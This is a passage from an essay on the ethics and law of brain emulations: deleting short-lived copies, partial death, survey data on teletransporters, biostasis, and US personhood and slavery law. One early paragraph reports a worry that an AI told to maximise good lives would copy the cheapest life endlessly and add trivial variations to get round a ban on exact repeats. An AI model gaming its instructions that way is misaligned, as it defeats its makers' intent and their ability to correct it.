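His most awkward problem comes from small differences. Suppose two runs of Alice's life differ only in that a pixel in her vision briefly changes shade in one of them. If an exact repeat would be worthless, it would be strange for that flicker to make the second run worth a whole life. So anyone who discounts exact copies should also discount near copies, and then has to say how near. Kent worries that an AI instructed to produce as many good lives as possible would find the good life that takes the fewest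 resources and run it everywhere, and that if its makers forbade exact repeats, it would add trivial variations. He also warns that measuring similarity between lives could become a coded way to dehumanise some group of people, and suggests treating any two people now living as infinitely different.

Most of this reasoning doesn't apply to Tomas's bad hour. A billion identical Alices seem disappointing because variety is good, but the badness of distress doesn't depend on variety. Somebody could prefer a thousand different people to a thousand Alices and still count a thousand hours of distress. But someone who accepts replication futility because she thinks identical runs produce only one set of experiences has to count one hour. If she also discounts near copies, the dispute matters in practice, because a thousand copies of Tomas sorting slightly different photographs would count as little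 more than one man having a bad time, although each of them would separately want it to stop. That seems a good reason not to extend the discount from happy lives to suffering.

### Forgetting, dying and growing apart

Even if the hour were pleasant, the firm would delete a thousand copies when it ended. Anders Sandberg, interviewed for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. Emulations who can be restored from a backup undergo only what he calls "partial deaths".

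Hanson's 1994 comparison of a partial death to a forgotten drunken evening makes the death sound minor, since nobody thinks the person at the party died. The comparison is most convincing for a copy who ends after one hour. For a copy who ends after a year, the loss is like waking from an accident with a year missing, including the friendships and skills gained in it. Most people would call that a serious injury, though not a death. The comparison also works only if somebody wakes up the next morning. If the firm never runs Tomas's file again, nobody is left who could have remembered the hour, so its loss is not a case of forgetting.

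Other people hold that a new person begins with each branch and dies when it ends. On this view the firm kills a thousand people in the hour, and a copy stopped after an hour is as dead as one stopped after a year. Each loses whatever life she would otherwise have had. A critic will say that a technician who starts the file by mistake and stops it after one second can't have done something as bad as killing an adult. But killing a patient one second after she wakes from an anaesthetic is no less bad because she was awake so briefly. The critic has to explain why stopping the copy is less bad when another person with the same memories exists elsewhere.

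Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Michael Cerullo of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who proposes that personal identity can branch, with each copy "maintaining a continuity of consciousness with the original". If so, Tomas survives the deletion of one branch as long as another runs. But the deleted branch's experience still ends, and continuity with the original doesn't give that copy anything to look forward to after the hour.

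A compromise is to say that the loss grows as the copy diverges from the file. Deleting her after a second loses almost nothing, and deleting her after many years is close to an ordinary death. This sounds sensible, but it doesn't tell a controller whether short runs are better than long ones, because short runs mean more deletions. Let the loss from one copy grow as tᵏ, where t is the time since the save, and count the loss of a copy who ends after a year as 1. Splitting that year into 8,760 hour-long copies gives a total loss of

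8,760 × (1/8,760)ᵏ.

| How the loss grows | One copy, ended after a year | 8,760 copies, each ended after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to time (k = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Slowly at first, with the square of time (k = 2) | 1 | About 0.0001 |
| Quickly at first, with the square root of time (k = ½) | 1 | About 94 |

When the work is routine, the loss from ending a copy seems to grow slowly at first. Few people would miss the memory of an hour spent on invoices, but a year can change what they care about. However, a copy who learns that she is a copy with an hour left may change more in that minute than she would in a month of routine work. A controller who relies on copies diverging slowly therefore has another motive to keep them from learning what they are.

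### What philosophers answered

The 2009 survey that Shulman cites was the first of two PhilPapers surveys by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers. In 2020 they again asked their colleagues about the duplicating machine, or teletransporter, and added a question about uploading.

| Case | Accept or lean towards survival | Accept or lean towards death |
|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36% | 31% |
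| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35% | 40% |
| Uploading, 2020 | About 27% | 54% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or gave another answer. The two surveys drew on different groups of philosophers, so the rise from 31% to 40% is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

The teletransporter is the closer match to deleting a copy that has a backup. In both, one body or process ends and another starts with the same memories, except that the backup lacks the last hour. Anyone who thinks the traveller dies should probably think the deleted copy dies too, however many backups there are.

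The uploading figures are harder to apply because philosophers might answer "death" for different reasons. One might think software can't be conscious, in which case deleting a copy kills nobody, while another might think the emulation is a new conscious person, whom deletion would kill. The surveys also didn't cover a copy who ends while others like her go on. But they show that a firm can't claim anything like expert agreement that its deleted workers have merely forgotten an hour.

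### Whether a good hour is enough

Suppose the firm goes back to giving Tomas claims he enjoys. Each copy has a good hour that nobody would have had otherwise, and feels no pain when it ends. Defenders of meat-eating have long made a similar argument about pigs that live short, pleasant lives and would never have existed if nobody ate pork.

This conflates the decision to start a copy with the decision to end him. The prospect of a good hour is a reason to start him, but having enjoyed it is no reason to end him. The firm's separate reason for ending him is that a fresh copy works better on the same hardware. If the hardware really could run for only an hour, starting Tomas might be kind. A dying person offered one more good hour may well accept it, as Alice might. But the firm set the limit itself, and could keep a copy running for another dollar an hour.

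A copy of Tomas also remembers decades of life and has plans for the weekend, unlike a creature that naturally lives for an hour. If he regards the retired Tomas at home as his own future, the plans will go ahead, and the hour only has to be worth having. If he is a new person, he loses the weekend and everything after it. Depending on which view of survival is right, running him for an hour can be a small benefit to him or nearly as bad as killing him.

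The firm has to act without knowing which view is right. If p is the probability that ending a copy is a death, ending n copies means an expected np deaths. At p = 10%, a thousand deletions mean 100 expected deaths. In the earlier invented example, restarting every hour instead of after each ten-hour working day raised output by only 36%, a very small benefit compared with those deaths. This reasoning gets silly when p is one in a billion, because it would then forbid almost anything. But a firm would struggle to justify so low a probability when 40% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 leaned towards death in the closest case.

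Live Science raises the case of an emulation who volunteers for an agonising and fatal experiment, on condition that the suffering copy is deleted and a backup restored. Current rules on self-experimentation forbid this, though Sandberg notes that opinions about acceptable suffering and risk have changed over time. The restored volunteer would remember no pain, and her death may amount to only a gap in her memory. But if Duplication is true, the pain still happened, and there was as much of it as if she had remembered it.

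### Pausing, storing and deleting

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for animals. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, it says researchers should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model. He extends this caution to people because he thinks it is better to assume an emulation has feelings and rights than to find out too late. A firm that followed his advice would treat Tomas's distress as real even if its engineers doubted that software could feel.

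Sandberg's rule for deletion is that if it is wrong to switch off life support for a biological human, it is also wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. He recognizes that this could be expensive, because early scans may produce brain-damaged people. Laboratories could end up caring for many emulated "patients" who need a lot of computing power, have no realistic chance of a cure and teach the researchers nothing. He is unsure whether scientists could put such people in storage and try to make a better version.

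Storage has one large advantage over deletion: it can be reversed. If people later decide that ending a copy is a death, they can restart the ones they stored. A firm could save each copy of Tomas at the end of his hour, so that he loses no memories and the ending becomes a pause. A simple model of a human brain might need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, so a thousand complete files would take 1.3 to 2.6 exabytes. Storing only what had changed since the common save should take much less.

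A pause also does harm if it lasts long enough. The copy feels no gap, but his friends grow old and his skills go out of date. If nobody ever restarts him, he is no better off than if the firm had deleted him. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to run from time to time. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that she can deal with ordinary society. A firm that ran Tomas for one second a year could say it had never stopped him, so a right to run would mean little without some right about speed.

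Storing people may not always be the safer choice for them. Each stored file is another that a thief could copy and put to work. Acevedo, who had seen what people did with his file, wanted every copy deleted.

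## The preserved brain and the law that would protect it

People who have their brains preserved accept the risk of such theft because the alternative is to stay dead. Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher in Ohio, signs up with a biostasis firm, which preserves people after death in the hope that somebody can revive them later. She dies in 2026, and the firm fixes her brain with chemicals and freezes it. Decades later, someone may scan it and run her as an emulation.

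### What practitioners expect

People who work in biostasis think emulation is the most likely way to bring someone like Ruth back. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports a survey sent to 46 of them between April and June 2025, which 22 answered. On average, respondents gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. They gave 53% to molecular nanotechnology, which would rebuild the brain with machines that handle single atoms, and 23% to repairing the brain's cells.

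These figures are probably too high. The respondents came mostly from one biostasis conference and its speakers' networks, and they were asked to assume that the organisations storing the brains would survive. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median of only 40%, even for an ideally preserved animal brain.

The practitioners were also asked whether the best possible emulation of themselves would be a revival, with their experience continuing. Sixteen of the 22 at least leaned towards yes, and five towards no. People who expect to wake as the emulation have the most reason to sign up, but the researchers add that they may also worry more about running on an "operating system controlled by someone not necessarily having your best interests in mind".

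*3. Uploading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who knew uploading meant slavery would refuse it, except perhaps if it were their only way to avoid death. Ruth is in that position, so the risk that she would refuse may not stop firms from enslaving her.

### The brain as human remains

American law would treat Ruth's preserved brain as part of a corpse, not as a patient. No regulator has approved biostasis as a medical treatment, and preservation can't legally begin until a doctor has declared her dead. US courts have traditionally held that nobody owns a corpse, though relatives have a right to bury it. Biostasis firms therefore rely on anatomical gift acts, state laws that let people leave their bodies to medicine or research.

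Those laws can override a family's wishes. Orville Richardson had paid Alcor, an Arizona firm, to preserve his head, but when he died in 2009 his brother and sister buried him. The next year the Iowa Court of Appeals ruled that they had to agree to his exhumation so that Alcor could have his remains.

But the dead can't sue. When bodies thawed in a cryonics vault at Chatsworth, California, in the 1970s, relatives sued, and a jury compensated the relatives for their own suffering. If Ruth outlasts everyone who cares about her, there may be nobody left to complain.

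A trust could partly solve this. Ruth can't leave money to herself, because her estate passes to her heirs, but she could leave it to trustees who would pay for her storage, watch the firm and take it to court. When she woke, they might have trouble giving her the remaining money if the law said that software can't own anything. Legislators could model a law on the trusts that US states already allow for the care of pets, which can't own property either.

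### The scan as data

After the scan, current law protects the firm's interest in the resulting file more than Ruth's. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that John Moore did not own the cell line researchers had grown from his spleen, though he could sue his doctor for hiding the research plan from him. Courts that reasoned the same way would probably not give Ruth's heirs ownership of her scan. Copyright is unlikely to help them either, because it protects creative expression and a faithful scan adds none. The firm could treat the file as a trade secret and sue anyone who stole it, but only for the firm's own losses.

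Privacy law has similar gaps. Federal health-privacy rules protect a dead person's records for 50 years, but they apply mainly to healthcare providers and insurers, and a biostasis firm is probably neither. California added "neural data" to its consumer privacy law in 2024, but the definition covers information from measuring nervous system activity, and Ruth's brain had none when the firm scanned it.

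That leaves Ruth's contract, which could forbid the firm to sell the file or start it without a guardian's approval. But the contract wouldn't bind someone who stole the file, and it may no longer protect her if the firm fails. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court let it sell its customers' data to a non-profit led by one of its founders. Living customers could delete their data before the sale, but Ruth would have no way to delete her file.

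Publicity rights, which give people some control over commercial use of their identity, cover even less of what a controller would do. Tennessee's rules, as summarised by the law firm Orrick, let people sue over unauthorised uses of their name, photograph, voice or likeness, and over tools made mainly to produce a person's likeness or voice. A firm might break these rules by having Ruth's copy give public lessons with her face and voice, but probably not by having her mark exam papers, because it would be using her judgement and nobody outside the firm would see or hear her.

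### Whether the Thirteenth Amendment could reach her

The firm now starts the file and puts Ruth to work. Since 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has banned "slavery" and "involuntary servitude", except as punishment for a crime. Unlike most of the Constitution, it applies to private employers as well as governments.

The wording helps Ruth a little, because it bans a condition without limiting the ban to persons. The Fourteenth Amendment, by contrast, guarantees due process and equal protection to any "person". The forum post *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding "Personhood" for Nonhuman Intelligences* quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution never defines that word.

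In 2012, however, a federal court in California held that only people can be slaves under the Thirteenth Amendment. The animal-rights group PETA had sued on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld.

Ruth's lawyer could say that an orca was never a human being, whereas Ruth remembers being one for seventy years. The amendment's history also supports her case. Before 1865, state law made people property, so it would be odd if a state could now avoid the amendment by declaring that its workers weren't people. The firm's lawyer would answer that even the original Constitution called enslaved people "persons", and that the only human being in this case died in 2026 and has a death certificate. No court has faced such a case, and a judge could reasonably rule for either side.

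Even if the amendment covers emulations, a copy who has been deceived might not be in involuntary servitude. *United States v. Kozminski* (1988) concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who worked unpaid on a Michigan dairy farm. The Supreme Court decided that "involuntary servitude" in a federal criminal law required force, legal coercion or threats of either. A copy of Ruth who cheerfully marks papers for an hour, because the firm has told her it is 2027 and a colleague is ill, has faced none of these. Congress later passed a broader law against forced labour, but it still requires some form of coercion, and it protects a "person", which may not include a copy.

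Her lawyer would do better to argue that she is a slave because the firm can copy, sell and delete her, a test similar to the 1926 definition. Any contract she signed before death would be a weak defence for the firm. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court treated workers whose employer forced them to work off a debt as being in servitude, even if they had first agreed to the arrangement.

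The amendment also gives Congress power to enforce the ban by legislation, so Congress would not have to wait for a judge. It could probably pass a law that explicitly covered emulations.

### State laws on who cannot be a person

State legislatures have meanwhile begun to move the other way. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine that have passed or considered measures denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. The legislators had cases other than Ruth's in mind. The sponsor of Idaho's measure warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026).

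Idaho's law came first. It passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, according to Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), and took effect on 1 July 2022. It provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", according to Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023). The section doesn't define artificial intelligence. Ruth could argue that her intelligence is natural, though it runs on an artificial machine, and the firm could reply that a machine is an inanimate object whatever runs on it.

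Utah's law, in force since 1 May 2024, forbids courts and the legislature to recognise personhood in eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, plants and weather. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens". Biologists assign animals to a species by their bodies and descent. An emulation like Ruth has no body of her own and descends only from a scan, so a court would probably rule that she isn't human. But the law doesn't define artificial intelligence, so if a judge accepted that Ruth was still human, nothing on the list would clearly exclude her.

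The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, asked a Utah court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional (*Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025). The Regulatory Review listed the case as pending in June 2026.

The law is much clearer in Tennessee. Public Chapter 781, which took effect in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms and "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" from the state code's definition of a "person", according to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. An emulation is a software program by definition. Laws against homicide, kidnapping and forced labour generally protect persons, so in Tennessee a controller could probably delete Ruth without committing any crime against her.

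An earlier draft, which LegiList's *SB 837* preserves, defined a natural person as a living member of Homo sapiens, and a lawyer could at least have disputed whether Ruth was living. The campaign site Elect Michele quotes one sponsor, Senator Pody, as wanting a line between man-made systems and "God-created life", and Ruth had moved from the second category to the first.

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do the most to give a controller power over Ruth. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which describes an emulation well. It declares all such systems nonsentient, so a court could not consider evidence that Ruth was suffering. It also bars them from owning property and assigns whatever they earn to the person responsible for running them. It defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates,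 or otherwise exercises authority over" the system, which includes a controller.

According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, had the narrower aim of stopping people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it. Another part of the bill would achieve that without ruling on what the systems feel, by making owners liable for the harm their systems do. In News From The States' *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future*, Claggett says that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". The comparison is fair for chatbots but not for Ruth, who was human before she was software. As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* listed three committee hearings in autumn 2025 and no vote.

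Liebman points out that North Dakota's 2023 law, which some lists count as a ban, only defines "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. Oklahoma's House passed a ban 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. The sponsor told HPPR that he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Missouri bill had cleared a second House committee by April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Bills in South Carolina and Washington, both pending in June, reuse Utah's list. A Kentucky legislator has requested a bill for 2027 that resembles Tennessee's law, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

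None of the measures that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the science. Tony Rost, a contributor, suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Either would help Ruth, who may not wake until long after everyone who voted on these laws has died. A state law can't override the Thirteenth Amendment, but until a federal court or Congress extends the amendment to emulations, she would have little besides state law to rely on.

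### Rights on somebody else's hardware

A law for emulations would have to work on computers their controllers own. *3. Uploading* offers lawmakers two choices: give uploads rights as close to human rights as possible, or forbid uploading. A ban would protect Ruth from slavery, but she would remain dead.

If an emulated person became a legal person on waking, nobody could lawfully sell her, keep her wages or delete her while she was running. Inspectors could enforce this at first, because even a simple model of a human brain would need more than a petabyte of memory, and machines with that much memory sit in data centres that a state can license. Enforcement would get much harder once the hardware fitted in a cupboard.

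Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that personhood for advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They doubt that the architecture of today's artificial networks can support consciousness, but that objection doesn't apply to a copied brain. Their other objection, that such systems are too much like swarms to be persons, is harder to answer for emulations. If emulations were legal persons, a controller who started a thousand copies of Ruth would create a thousand citizens, each with a claim to go on living.

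If the law recognizes someone as a person only once she is woken, her sleeping file is still property, and a firm could sell it to a buyer who wakes her somewhere with weaker laws. The old rule that nobody can own a corpse would protect her better than the rules about data. If it applied to brain files, a firm could hold one only as a custodian, with duties to the person in it.

A right to stop, or to be deleted, is meant to protect an emulated person from a controller who keeps her running against her will, like the police officer in "White Christmas". But the controller chooses everything she sees, so a stop button in her virtual classroom may not be connected to anything. Some chips can already prove to a distant computer which program they are running. A law could require that proof from any machine that runs emulations, along with a direct line from the copy to an independent registrar,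 though pirates would use machines without these safeguards.

A controller could also torment Ruth until she asked for deletion and then claim to have respected her choice. The registrar should therefore pause her first and have someone ask her again in better conditions. Deleting the file is harder to decide than deleting one copy, because one Ruth may want every trace of herself destroyed while another wants to keep a backup, and both have equal claims to the file.

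Requiring consent for every copy would outlaw mass production from a stolen or purchased file. Encryption could enforce this rule by requiring a new key from Ruth or her guardian each time she is started. But while she runs, the computer must hold her state in a usable form, and whoever has the machine may find a way to copy it. Music companies had the same problem, since a device that can play a recording can usually be made to copy it.

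The rule also has a problem with the first start of someone in Ruth's position. The original is dead and no copy exists yet, so nobody can give fresh consent, and instructions she wrote before her death would have to replace it. A law could at least require that the first copy wake with no job waiting, be told the true date, and have time to decide whether she wants any more copies.

Voting rights raise the opposite worry, that a controller might make copies to use their votes. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and on election day a firm starts 20,000 copies of one devoted employee. If hardware costs $1 an hour per copy, the firm could run them all for an hour and buy a majority for $20,000. *3. Uploading* would prevent this by giving each original one vote, which all the copies share. This rule is unusually easy to enforce, because officials need only a register of originals and don't have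 to find or inspect any computer.

Sharing a vote works badly in an economy like Hanson's, though. If copies of a thousand people did most of the world's work, they would have a thousand votes between them, against billions for people with bodies. A pirate could also dilute Ruth's vote by secretly starting 999,999 copies of her, since an equal split would leave the lawful copy with a millionth of a vote. The rule would therefore have to ignore copies she never authorised.

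The essay also divides a person's human rights and moral worth among the copies, which seems a mistake. Although a copy with a thousandth of a vote still has a small say in an election, a right not to be tortured protects nobody if it is divided that way. Bostrom argues that a thousand copies in pain have a thousand pains. If he is right, treating them as one unit of moral worth would also make each copy's suffering count for less whenever the controller started another.

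In a reply under the essay, its author argues that advanced societies have to treat people fairly, because even a few resentful people with technical skills could do enormous damage. A commenter doubts that this applies to uploads, since their controllers could power down the troublemakers or copy them less often. The commenter is probably right about emulations whom a controller restarts every hour, because they have no time to become dangerous. They would need other people to demand rights for them.
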